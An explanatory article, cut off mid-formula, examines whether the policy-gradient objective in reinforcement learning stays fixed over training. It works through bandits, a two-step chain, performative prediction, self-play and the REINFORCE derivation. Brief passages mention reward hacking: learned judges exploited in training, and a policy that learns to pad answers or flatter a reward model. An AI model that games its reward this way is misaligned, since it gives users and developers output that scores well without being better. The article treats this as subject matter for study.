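# Whether the policy-gradient objective is a fixed function over parameter space

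## Background: learning from data the learner produces

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. An algorithm then adjusts the program so that high rewards come up more often. Reinforcement learning has traditionally been used for game playing and robot control, and is now also used to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that directly change the numbers inside the program in small steps, each in a direction that should raise the average reward.

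### A model that samples its own answers

Suppose a language model is given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?". At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, repeating until the response ends. Eight responses to the same prompt can therefore all differ, and perhaps three of them end in 408. A short checking program gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. The training algorithm then changes the model to make responses like the three correct ones more probable, and samples a new batch from the changed model.

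Researchers describe this loop with terms that are older than language models. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) presents them in their usual form. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For the language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token. The parameters θ are the numbers that determine the policy, here the weights of a neural network, and π_θ is the policy with parameters θ. The environment is everything outside the policy, including the supply of prompts and the checker. An episode is one run from start to finish. A trajectory is the record of an episode's states, actions and rewards, which here amounts to a prompt and its sampled response.

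The return is the total reward of one episode. Lehmann's definition shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, but the plain total is enough when the only reward comes at the end of a response. The policy draws its actions at random, so the return varies between episodes, and training should raise its average. For the policy with parameters θ, this average is called the expected return, J(θ). When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the expected return on a single prompt x is the probability that a sampled response is correct, called the success probability p_θ(x).

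Real training runs look much like this. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model on maths, coding and logic problems and computed the rewards with fixed rules. On maths problems with a definite result, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could check it. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that followed the required format. DeepSeek did not use neural networks as judges on these tasks because it had observed that such judges can be exploited during large-scale training. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on the same kind of training, treats each complete response as one trajectory and typically assigns 1 to a correct answer and 0 or −1 to a wrong one. Only the final answer counts, so a response that reaches 408 through two mistakes that cancel out receives the full reward.

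### Where the data come from

In supervised learning, the data exist before training starts. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) start from a set of labelled examples that have already been observed, and assume that each is drawn from the same distribution. For the arithmetic model, the data would be a file of questions with solutions that people wrote. Training raises the probability that the model gives to those solutions, and its error on the file falls. The file, including the entry for 17 × 24, stays the same however well the model does. We can therefore compare two versions of the model by running both on the same file.

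Reinforcement learning on language models can look deceptively like supervised learning. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce it to four steps: sampling prompts, having the model generate responses, getting an outside source such as crowd workers or a checking program to label the responses good or bad, and fine-tuning the model on the result. The last step is close to an ordinary supervised update, except that, as they note, the model being trained generated the outputs.

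Because the model produces its own training data, the data changes as the model improves. Suppose the early model often gives the wrong answer 398. Early batches contain many examples of this mistake, which earn no reward. By the time the model is right nine times out of ten, 398 rarely appears, so later batches contain little evidence about it. Correct answers must also appear at least occasionally before training can make them more frequent. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the starting model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, fine-tuning on them won't work, however sophisticated the algorithm.

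Data that come from the policy the next update will change are called on-policy data. They do not have to be collected in advance, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) treats as a significant difference from other kinds of learning. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, a learner can get stuck in the short term by training on its own behaviour. In the longer term the shift in data is useful, because forgetting bad behaviour can help the learner leave unproductive parts of the problem. A replay buffer, which stores older experience and mixes it into training, eases the short-term difficulty, but too large a buffer hinders the forgetting.

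### Does training maximise one thing?

In supervised learning, training reduces the error on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the policy, and the next update uses data produced by the changed policy. The data therefore change during training, but it does not follow that the objective changes at every step, or that no single quantity increases over the whole run.

Policy-gradient code usually contains a "loss", the standard name in machine learning for a number that training should push down. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the chapter on policy optimisation in the company's Spinning Up course, warns that this number is not a loss in the usual sense, because the data behind it depend on the parameters and it does not measure performance. It is useful only because, at the current parameters and with fresh data from them, its slope shows which way to change the parameters to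 improve performance. After one step, it is no longer connected to performance. An algorithm can push the loss on one batch down without limit while the policy gets much worse, and according to OpenAI this is what usually happens. The chapter advises ignoring the loss and watching the average return.

That advice makes sense only if average return is steadier than the loss. Lehmann assumes this when defining a policy-gradient algorithm as any method that updates θ by gradient ascent on a performance measure J. J takes only a parameter vector, not the training history, and returns one number. But J is an average over trajectories that the policy generates, so it is fair to ask whether the history can be left out.

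The objective J is a fixed function if its value at θ does not depend on which parameters training visited earlier. An engineer could test this by saving the model's parameters at step 1,000 and measuring their average reward, training on to step 5,000, then loading the saved copy and measuring again, with enough samples to make chance unimportant. If J is fixed, the average reward will be the same both times; otherwise it could be higher or lower the second time.

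### Selection and control

The answer affects how people reason about trained models. A common approach treats training as a process that favours some models over others. For example, in the "behavioral selection model" from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, training favours a pattern of thinking in an AI to the extent that the behaviour it leads to causes that pattern to be selected.

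Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argued that the word "optimisation" covers two rather different things. He was responding to a definition of "optimiser" that admitted only systems that search internally through a space of possibilities. His standard example of selection is a search algorithm such as simulated annealing, which builds a candidate (one setting of a network's weights, say), finds out how good it is, and tries again. Such a process has four features:

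1. It can try any candidate in the space, though it seldom has time to try them all.
2. It gets direct feedback on the quality of each candidate it tries.
3. The quality of a candidate does not depend on earlier choices.
4. Only the final output matters.

His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. The missile flies one path and gets full feedback only on that outcome. Every steering decision counts, and each one changes what the missile can still do. Judging how well it did requires reasoning about paths it never took.

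Demski offered these as two clusters of cases, without a formal definition, and he spent much of the essay on examples that fit the features imperfectly. He places stochastic gradient descent, the method of small steps on random samples of data that trains most neural networks, "solidly" on the selection side, although it gets only a noisy measure of quality. Local search also fits there, even though it looks only at small modifications of its current candidate, because the other candidates remain available throughout. He names reinforcement learning as a contrary case for the third feature, because previous choices can completely change how good a later choice is. In game playing, they can also change which options exist.

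He also compares selection to offline work, where only the end result matters, so gradient descent can run for millions of steps before it does anything impressive. He compares control to online work, where each outcome counts as it happens, as it would for a network that kept learning inside a live website. Reinforcement learning grew out of the online setting, but people very often use it offline to produce an effective agent.

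Hardt and Recht give technical measures for much the same contrast. PAC (probably approximately correct) error counts only the shortfall of the learner's final policy. Regret adds up the shortfall at every step, including the steps used for learning. They also show that the two measures are closely related, which is some reason not to rely too heavily on the offline–online distinction. Demski also has a doubt about the distinction, because evolution by natural selection is plainly selection in his sense, yet it looks more like an online process. He ends the essay by calling himself "somewhat confused" about the whole matter.

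Demski sets aside the odd case of a search whose objective depends on the choices it makes along the way. A policy-gradient run would be such a search if J changed with the history of training. If J is a fixed function, each parameter vector has a quality that doesn't depend on that history, so the third feature can hold for the training process even where it fails for an agent's moves in a game.

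### A two-armed bandit

The puzzle already arises in about the smallest problem that reinforcement learning has. A multi-armed bandit is a set of slot machines, and an action is a pull on one of them. Hardt and Recht define the problem as one with no state at all, so a pull changes nothing about the machines and the payout depends only on the arm and on chance. Let there be two arms, and remove even the chance: arm 1 always pays 1 and arm 2 always pays 0.7. The policy has a single parameter θ and pulls arm 1 with probability

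p = σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)),

and arm 2 with probability 1 − p. The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. At θ = 0 it gives p = 0.5, at θ = 2 about 0.88, and at θ = −2 about 0.12. An episode is one pull, so the return is whatever that arm pays. The best policy pulls arm 1 every time. Raising θ brings p as close to 1 as one likes, but no finite θ gets it there.

A supervised learner would train on a fixed dataset that somebody else had collected, say 100 past pulls with 50 on each arm. The policy-gradient learner collects its own data as it trains. At θ = −2, a batch of 100 pulls contains about 12 on arm 1. If training raises θ to 2, the next batch contains about 88.

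Demski counts the bandit as a control problem even though its arms never change, because the gambler receives each payout and has to weigh trying uncertain arms against staying with the best one so far. By contrast, when someone tunes θ in a simulator and keeps only the final value, trying bad values along the way uses only computing time.

Suppose two training runs reach θ = 0 from opposite sides. The first starts at θ = −3, where it pulls arm 2 about 95% of the time, and climbs to 0. The second starts at θ = 3, where it pulls arm 1 about 95% of the time, and some unlucky updates bring it down to 0. In the early batches, almost all payouts are 0.7 in the first run and 1 in the second. At θ = 0, both runs pull each arm half the time, and neither has changed the machines.

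## Expected return as a function of the parameters, and the conditions that keep it fixed

At θ = 0 the bandit policy pulls each arm half the time, so its average payout is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. That holds for the run that climbed to 0 and for the run that fell to it. The same sum works for every θ:

J(θ) = σ(θ) × 1 + (1 − σ(θ)) × 0.7 = 0.7 + 0.3 σ(θ)

The formula does not depend on earlier pulls, so anyone who knows the two payouts can draw the whole curve of expected return before training starts. It rises from 0.74 at θ = −2 to 0.85 at θ = 0 and 0.96 at θ = 2. Training moves the policy along this curve, and the data change because the policy has moved.

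### The sum over trajectories

Longer episodes need more bookkeeping, but the argument is the same. A trajectory, written τ, starts in some state s₀. The policy picks an action a₀, the environment moves to a state s₁, the policy picks a₁, and so on to the end. Let ρ(s₀) be the probability that an episode starts in s₀. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the transition probability, the chance that the environment moves to state s′ after action a in state s. The probability of a whole trajectory is then a product:

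Pr_θ(τ) = ρ(s₀) · π_θ(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π_θ(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Each trajectory has a return R(τ), and the expected return is the average of these returns, weighted by how probable the trajectories are:

J(θ) = Σ_τ Pr_θ(τ) R(τ)

*Quantum policy gradient algorithms* (2022) gives the value of a policy in this form, with the environment's dynamics as a separate factor that does not contain θ. The start distribution ρ and the reward R do not contain θ either, so only the policy factors change when θ changes. Once the start distribution, transitions and rewards are fixed, θ determines every weight in the sum, and therefore J(θ), whether or not any training takes place.

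The mix of states that the policy visits does change during training. A robot that learns to open doors sees more of the rooms behind them, but the doors work as they did before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the transition model strongly affects which trajectories occur but does not depend on the policy parameters.

For a language model, the start distribution is the distribution of prompts, and the transitions are deterministic because each chosen token is added to the text. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the probability of a trajectory into the same start, policy and transition parts, and only the policy part contains θ. With a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness, J(θ) is the success probability p_θ(x) averaged over prompts. If half the prompts are 17 × 24, which the model gets right with probability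 0.375, and half are an easier sum that it gets right with probability 0.9, then J is about 0.64. A real model has too many possible responses to compute J exactly, so engineers estimate it from samples. The estimate varies from batch to batch while J(θ) stays the same.

### A two-step chain

The bandit involves only one decision, while *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) uses an example with two in sequence. The agent starts in state 1, where action 1 leads to state 2 and action 2 ends the episode with no reward. In state 2 both actions end the episode, with a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. The policy has one parameter per state and takes action 1 with probability σ(θ₁) in state 1 and σ(θ₂) in state 2.

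Only three trajectories are possible. The agent can stop at once, with probability 1 − σ(θ₁). It can go on and then choose wrongly, with probability σ(θ₁)(1 − σ(θ₂)). Or it can take action 1 twice, with probability σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), which is the only way to earn the reward. The sum over trajectories therefore reduces to

J(θ₁, θ₂) = σ(θ₁) σ(θ₂)

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Chance of action 1 in state 1 | Chance of action 1 in state 2 | J |
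|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

An episode reaches state 2, and so contains evidence about the second decision, exactly when the policy takes action 1 in state 1. This happens in about 50% of episodes at (0, 2) and about 88% at (2, 0). The two policies would therefore give a learner quite different data, although both have an expected return of 0.44.

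J also depends on whether the designer discounts rewards. The discounted objective multiplies a reward that arrives t steps into the episode by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, while the undiscounted objective adds the rewards up unchanged. In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, one action earns a reward of 1 immediately and the other earns a reward of 2 after two steps. If p is the probability of choosing the immediate reward, the undiscounted J is 2 − p, and the discounted J with γ = 1/2 is 1/2 + p/2. The undiscounted J is highest at p = 0 and the discounted J at p = 1, so maximising them leads to opposite policies. The designer has to choose which one to maximise, but each is a fixed function of the parameters and doesn't depend on the history of training.

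### Parameters in the distribution, or in the quantity averaged

A supervised loss is also an average. It has the form

L(θ) = E_{z∼D}[ℓ(z; θ)]

where E means the average, z is an example drawn from a distribution D, and ℓ is the model's error on it. The weights come from D, which does not contain θ, and the thing being averaged does contain it. In J(θ) = E_{τ∼Pr_θ}[R(τ)] it is the other way round. The return of a given trajectory is fixed and θ sits in the weights.

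The arithmetic model shows that this matters little to whether the objective is fixed. Treat the answer to 17 × 24 as a single action and let p be the probability that the model answers 408. A supervised learner with 408 in its training file usually minimises −log p, which is 0.98 at p = 0.375 and 0.11 at p = 0.9. A reinforcement learner with a checker maximises p. Both objectives are functions of p, which is a function of θ, and neither function changes during training. The learners differ only in where their examples come from, since the supervised learner uses the file and the reinforcement learner uses the model's own samples.

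A problem can also have θ in both places. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) starts from an average loss of this kind, where the model appears in ℓ(z; θ) and also influences the distribution of z. Its gradient has two terms:

E[ ∂ℓ(z; θ)/∂θ + ℓ(z; θ) · ∂log p_θ(z)/∂θ ]

Here p_θ(z) is the probability of example z when the model with parameters θ is in use. If the model does not influence the data, the second term vanishes, leaving the ordinary supervised gradient. If the scoring rule does not depend on θ, the first term vanishes, and the remaining term has the form of a policy gradient.

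### Fixing the random numbers in advance

A simulator makes it possible to move θ out of the distribution, so that J looks like a supervised average over a fixed dataset. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013), a method that dates from 2000, does this by removing the random number generator from the simulator.

A simulator normally takes a state and an action, draws random numbers internally and returns the next state. Ng and Jordan make the user supply the random numbers as a third input. If an action leads to state A with probability 1/3 and to state B otherwise, the simulator takes a number u between 0 and 1 and returns A if u is at most 1/3 and B otherwise. They then attach a list of such numbers to the start state. Each step uses the next number on the list, so the policy, start state and list together determine the entire episode. They prove that every policy has the same value in this rebuilt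 problem as in the original.

The method draws m start states, each with its list, and reuses these pairs, which Ng and Jordan call scenarios, for every policy it evaluates. It estimates a policy's value as the average return over the m scenarios.

In the two-step chain, a scenario is a pair of random numbers (u₁, u₂), and the policy takes action 1 in state 1 if u₁ ≤ σ(θ₁) and in state 2 if u₂ ≤ σ(θ₂). Suppose the four sampled scenarios are (0.12, 0.40), (0.73, 0.20), (0.35, 0.91) and (0.62, 0.84). At θ = (0, 0) both thresholds are 0.5, only the first pair earns the reward, and the estimate is 0.25. At θ = (2, 2) both thresholds are 0.88, every pair except (0.35, 0.91) earns the reward, and the estimate is 0.75 against a true value of 0.78. All possible pairs form a unit square, and the successful ones form a rectangle inside it with sides σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂), whose area is J. Training moves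 the corner of the rectangle but doesn't change the square, which now serves as the dataset.

Sampling from a language model can work the same way, because a program can use the model's probabilities to turn each random number into a token. The same weights and random numbers then give the same response. Different weights may turn the same numbers into a different response, so θ now enters through the mapping from numbers to responses.

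Estimates from a finite set of scenarios can be wrong, as estimates from a finite dataset can. Ng and Jordan prove for problems with two actions that, with enough scenarios, the estimates are close to the true values for every policy in the class at once. The number needed grows with the class's VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of behaviour its members can produce, and doesn't depend on the number of states. The guarantee is of limited use for a network with billions of weights, which can produce a great many patterns. The construction also needs access to the source of chance. As Ng and Jordan point out, a physical system that an experimenter can reset to any state doesn't readily provide this, because nobody can replay the same gust of wind for a different policy. J is still fixed in that case, but it is harder to compare two policies on equal terms.

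### The conditions

Three assumptions have been doing the work so far:

- The start distribution, the transition probabilities and the rewards do not change during training.
- Every episode starts afresh from the start distribution. If there are no episodes and J is the long-run average reward per step, the process must instead be ergodic, which means that it eventually forgets where it began.
- The expected return is a finite number.

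Nota and Thomas state most of these conditions formally. In their set-up, no part of the environment depends on θ, rewards are bounded, and episodes are certain to end under every policy they consider. With finitely many states, the average episode length is therefore finite too.

The expected return must be finite, which is usually the easiest condition to meet. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 at each step, and the episode ends at the first step where the policy doesn't press a button. If the policy presses with probability q at each step, the expected return is 1/(1 − q), which is 10 at q = 0.9 and 1,000 at q = 0.999. If the policy always presses, the return is infinite. A discount factor keeps it finite. With γ = 0.9, the expected return becomes 1/(1 − 0.9q), which never exceeds 10. A language model's response has a maximum length and usually a single reward at the end, so its expected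 return is finite without discounting.

Ergodicity matters in continuing tasks, where there may be no natural end at which to collect a return. *Incremental Policy Gradients for Online Reinforcement Learning Control* describes updates that do not wait for an episode to finish, including a version for average reward. Suppose a robot is rewarded for each delivery it makes in a building with a pit that has no exit. If its policy never goes near the pit, its long-run average is perhaps one delivery a minute. If the robot fell into the pit under an earlier policy, the same parameters produce no reward from then on. The average reward at θ then has no single value, because it depends on whether the robot was already in the pit when its parameters reached θ.

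### Environments that remember earlier training

The robot is one case of a general failure, in which something outside the parameters depends on what earlier policies did. Wear can cause this failure without any trap. Suppose arm 1 of the bandit loses 0.001 of its payout with every pull and nobody repairs it. Of the two runs that meet at θ = 0, suppose the one from below has made 200 pulls of arm 1 and the one from above has made 800. Arm 1 now pays 0.8 in the first run and 0.2 in the second, so the same policy averages 0.75 in the first and 0.45 in the second.

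Novelty bonuses make the reward depend on the learner's history by design. They encourage exploration by adding a reward for visiting states or trying actions that the learner has rarely tried. A common bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of earlier visits. Suppose we add it to the original bandit and measure the policy at θ = 0. When each arm has had 25 pulls, the bonus is 0.2 and the average reward is 1.05. When each arm has had 2,500 pulls, the bonus is 0.02 and the same parameters give an average of 0.87. J therefore fails the engineer's save-and-reload test from the last section.

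A reward model that keeps training also fails this condition. Where no program can check an answer, developers often train a second network to predict which responses people prefer, and use its score as the reward. If they train that network once and freeze it, the reward is as fixed as the rules DeepSeek used for maths answers, even if the network predicts preferences poorly. But suppose the scorer favours long answers and the policy learns to pad everything. The developers collect new human comparisons, which now include many padded answers, and retrain the scorer to mark them down. The policy saved just before the retraining would now get a lower average reward, although its weights have not changed. In another run, the policy might have learned to flatter instead, and the scorer would have been retrained to mark down flattery.

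In all these cases the objective is still a fixed function, J(θ, h), if it takes the record h as a second input. Here h is the pull counts, the wear on the machine or the current weights of the scorer. While h is constant, training increases a fixed function of θ, as is roughly the case between two retrainings of a reward model. Over a whole run h changes, so the average reward may be lower at step 5,000 than at step 1,000 even if the later policy is better by any constant standard.

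### Environments that respond to the current policy

Expected return can also remain a fixed function of the parameters when the environment depends on the current policy, as long as it doesn't depend on earlier ones. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper defines a map D(θ) from a model's parameters θ to the distribution of data that results from using the model. It assumes that this map never changes, so the same model always produces the same distribution. The model's average loss on that data, called the performative risk, is then a function of θ alone. Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning fits the framework, with the states and actions a policy visits as its data.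 *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that the map also covers several other areas of machine learning, including adversarial attacks.

*Performative Prediction* gives the example of a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. With squared error and μ = ε = 0.2, the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², a fixed parabola with its minimum at θ = 1/3.

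The natural way to train, which is to refit the model to the current coin after each deployment, does not find that point. Starting from a coin that ignores the model, refitting gives θ = 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25. There the model predicts 75% heads for X = 1, which is exactly right, so refitting no longer changes θ. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, and they call 1/3 performatively optimal. At 1/3 the model predicts 83% when the true probability is 77%, but the larger θ makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The average loss is 0.183 there and 0.1875 at the stable point. Retraining misses the optimum because each round treats the current data as given, and so uses only one of the gradient's two terms, the one that differentiates the loss.

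Retraining fails more dramatically in another of their examples, where the model predicts θ and the outcome is 0 if θ ≥ 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The retrained θ alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The performative risk is still a fixed function of θ, even though the target appears to keep moving. It equals θ² for θ ≥ 1/2 and (1 − θ)² for θ < 1/2, with its minimum at θ = 1/2.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, carried the idea over to environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy in use. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describe conventional reinforcement learning as the special case in which both stay fixed. Writing R_θ and P_θ for rewards and transitions that respond to θ, the gradient of J becomes

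∇J(θ) = E[R_θ ∇log π_θ] + E[∇R_θ] + E[R_θ ∇log P_θ]

where log π_θ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the policy's actions along a trajectory and log P_θ is the same sum for the environment's transitions. The ordinary policy gradient is the term with π_θ. The other two measure how the rewards and the transitions shift when the policy does, and the usual estimator leaves them out.

What this does to a training run is easiest to see on the bandit. Let arm 1 pay less the more the policy relies on it, like a fishing ground, so that it pays 1 − 0.5p when the policy pulls it with probability p. Arm 2 still pays 0.7. Then

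J = p(1 − 0.5p) + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.3p − 0.5p²

which is highest at p = 0.3, where it equals 0.745. The ordinary estimator sees only the payouts it receives. Arm 1 looks better than arm 2 as long as 1 − 0.5p is above 0.7, so training keeps raising p until it reaches 0.6. There both arms pay 0.7, and so does the policy, which could have earned as much by never touching arm 1. A run that starts near p = 0.05 climbs to the peak and then walks down the other side, under exact updates with no noise at all. The missing piece is E[∇R_θ], which takes 0.5p off the slope of J at every p.

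Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, prove a version of the longer formula and build an algorithm on it. They compared it with two methods that aim for a stable policy, using 20 runs of 1,000 iterations on a small grid world whose dynamics respond to the policy. Their algorithm's average return rose from around 0 to about 18, while one of the other methods stayed near 0 and the other improved little. They say the grid world is the only benchmark available for this kind of problem, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement of practical value.

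Computing the extra terms is the harder problem. An engineer can compute ∇log π_θ because the policy is a network on their own machine, but finding the corresponding derivative for a population of borrowers or a crowd of drivers requires a model of how these people react. Chen and Huang avoid this by estimating the gradient from the values of nearby policies, which requires no formula for the response. Their method depends even more on J being a fixed function, because comparing nearby policies makes no sense if J changes between the two measurements.

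When the environment responds gradually to the policy, the expected return in a given period depends on past policies as well as on θ. Basu and colleagues give the example of a bank whose approval rate changes the population's credit scores. In each period, the average score μ moves a fraction β of the way towards a level set by the current approval rate. Right after the bank changes its policy, it still faces the population its old policy left behind, so the same θ yields different profits in different periods. If the bank then keeps its policy fixed, the scores settle, and the long-run profit is a function of θ as long as the scores can settle at only one level. If lenient and strict histories lead to different levels under the same policy, the long-run profit also depends on the past. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) studies this gradual case,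 in which the new environment depends on both the previous environment and the policy.

### Self-play

In self-play, a learner improves by playing against itself. Let F(θ, φ) be the expected return of a player with parameters θ against an opponent with parameters φ. F is a fixed function of θ and φ because the rules of the game do not change. If the opponent never learns, φ is part of the environment, and the player maximises a fixed function of θ. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) calls this case optimisation and contrasts it with self-play, which generates a sequence of opponents.

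A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric if both players have the same actions and the same payoff rule. If A is a payoff table whose entry in row i and column j is what action i earns against action j, the two conditions together amount to A = −Aᵀ, the definition in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025). Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example. A policy playing a copy of itself must average zero, because the two sides are identical and whatever one wins the other loses. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) has a lemma that extends this to games with many moves. It shows that in a symmetric game both copies have the same expected return, so if the returns also sum to zero, each must be zero. Therefore F(θ, θ) = 0 for every θ, and the objective that a self-playing learner seems to be maximizing is constant.

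The learner's parameters still change. Take a policy that plays rock half the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Against a copy of itself, rock earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average, paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Weighted by how often the policy plays them, these sum to −0.05 + 0.09 − 0.04 = 0. The update will still raise the probability of paper, because paper does better than the average. In vector form the three numbers are Aπ, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) builds its "self-play operator" from the same vector with the sign reversed. The learner follows the partial derivative of F with respect to θ, holding the opponent fixed, and then replaces the opponent with a copy of its updated policy. The partial derivative with respect to the opponent's parameters is equal and opposite, so the total derivative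 is zero.

Self-play fits the performative picture. The environment contains an opponent that copies θ by a fixed rule, so J(θ) = F(θ, θ) is a fixed function. The term that the usual estimator leaves out completely cancels the ordinary gradient, so adding it back would stop all learning. Every policy is performatively optimal, which makes optimality useless as a goal. A performatively stable policy does as well as possible against a copy of itself, which makes it a Nash equilibrium of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each move a third of the time. The designer of a self-play system wants stability, which was a second-best result for the bank and the fishing ground.

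Self-play can improve a policy steadily or cycle, depending on the game. The 2019 paper on open-ended learning describes transitive games, where each player has a skill f and the expected result is f(θ) − f(φ). The derivative with respect to θ doesn't depend on the opponent, so self-play climbs the fixed function f, even though its own average result stays at zero. Rock-paper-scissors has no such skill function. Playing more paper makes scissors the best reply, playing more scissors favours rock, and the policy can cycle. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that self-play provably reaches a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, and can cycle in games with hidden information, such as poker.

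Language models are now trained in related ways. In *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026), one model alternates between writing specifications for small programs and writing programs that meet them, and a compiler checks the result. The model is rewarded for proposing a problem when exactly one of its own K attempts to solve it succeeds, so it learns to pose problems at the edge of its ability. If it solves a given problem with probability q and makes eight attempts, the expected reward for proposing that problem is 8q(1 − q)⁷. This falls from 0.39 to 0.03 as the model improves from q = 1/8 to q = 1/2, so here too the reward depends on θ.

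The full gradient of the proposer's reward would include E[∇R_θ], and for problems that the model solves more than one time in eight, this term would push it to solve them less often. Yang's update omits the term, crediting the proposer's tokens for posing good problems and the solver's tokens for solving them. AZR, an earlier system that Yang describes, rewards the proposer with one minus the solver's average success rate, so the omitted term there would directly reward the model for failing. Leaving the term out is sensible, but the update then no longer follows the gradient of the model's total reward.

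*ANCORA* also keeps a growing pool of problems. A new problem enters the pool if it differs enough from earlier ones and the solver has solved it at least once, and the system picks starting points from the pool by a rule that favours those it has seldom tried. In the run that Yang reports, proposals started only from the original hand-picked problems, but the system still chose among them by that rule. The start distribution therefore depends on what happened earlier in training, and so does the average training reward at a given θ. Scores on benchmarks outside the loop do not depend on this history once θ is given. After training from the problems of one benchmark, Dafny2Verus, Yang's model solved 36.2% of the problems in MBPP and 17.2% of those in HumanEval at the first attempt. On Dafny2Verus itself the share rose from 26.6% to 81.5%, but that is a test-time-training result, in which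 the model adapts to the benchmark it is tested on. All these figures come from one small model and single training runs.

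## The gradient of expected return, step by step

To find which way to move the parameters to raise expected return, an algorithm could change each one a little and measure the result. In the bandit, the policy averages about 0.8575 at θ = 0.1 and 0.8425 at θ = −0.1, and dividing the difference by 0.2 gives a slope of 0.075 at θ = 0. Kämmerer (2019), in *On Policy Gradients*, lists this finite-difference method among the ways to estimate a gradient and warns that it works poorly with many parameters. A network with a billion weights would need two billion measurements for a single step.

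Policy-gradient methods get the same slope from episodes of the current policy alone. Williams (1992) gives the classic derivation in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He differentiates the average reward for a given setting of the weights, assuming that the environment stays the same over time.

### The log-derivative trick

The gradient ∇J is the list of slopes of J, one for each parameter. The derivation starts from the sum over trajectories:

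J(θ) = Σ_τ Pr_θ(τ) R(τ)

The return of a given trajectory does not contain θ, so differentiating term by term affects only the probabilities:

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ ∇Pr_θ(τ) R(τ)

This is correct but of little practical use. The factors ∇Pr_θ(τ) are not probabilities, since some are negative and together they add up to zero, so nobody can estimate the sum by running the policy and averaging. The remedy is to multiply and divide each term by Pr_θ(τ):

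∇J(θ) = Σ_τ Pr_θ(τ) · [∇Pr_θ(τ) / Pr_θ(τ)] · R(τ)

The derivative of log p is 1/p times the derivative of p, so the bracket equals ∇log Pr_θ(τ). The sum is now an average over the policy's own trajectories:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log Pr_θ(τ) ]

The trajectory's score vector, ∇log Pr_θ(τ), gives the direction in which to move θ to make that trajectory more probable. Dividing by the probability also keeps common trajectories from counting too much, since a trajectory that comes up fifty times as often as another enters the average fifty times as often.

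In the bandit, the score is 1 − p for a pull of arm 1 and −p for a pull of arm 2. Weighting each arm by its probability and its payout gives

∇J = p × 1 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0.7 × (−p) = p(1 − p)(1 − 0.7)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.075, which matches the finite-difference slope. Differentiating J = 0.7 + 0.3σ(θ) directly gives the same formula, because the derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ). For two arms whose payouts differ by Δ, the gradient is p(1 − p)Δ. With Δ = 0.3, it is about 0.03 at both θ = 2 and θ = −2, although the policy at θ = 2 pulls arm 1 far more often.

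A learner does not know the payouts, so it has to estimate the gradient from its pulls. At θ = 0, each pull of arm 1 contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the estimate, and each pull of arm 2 contributes 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35. A batch with five pulls of each arm averages 0.075. Six pulls of arm 1 and four of arm 2 give 0.16, while four and six give −0.01, which has the wrong sign. The average over all possible batches is 0.075, the true gradient, so the estimator is unbiased, but the scatter around that average can still greatly affect a training run.

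Williams called his family of algorithms REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The update to a weight w is

Δw = α (r − b) ∂log π/∂w

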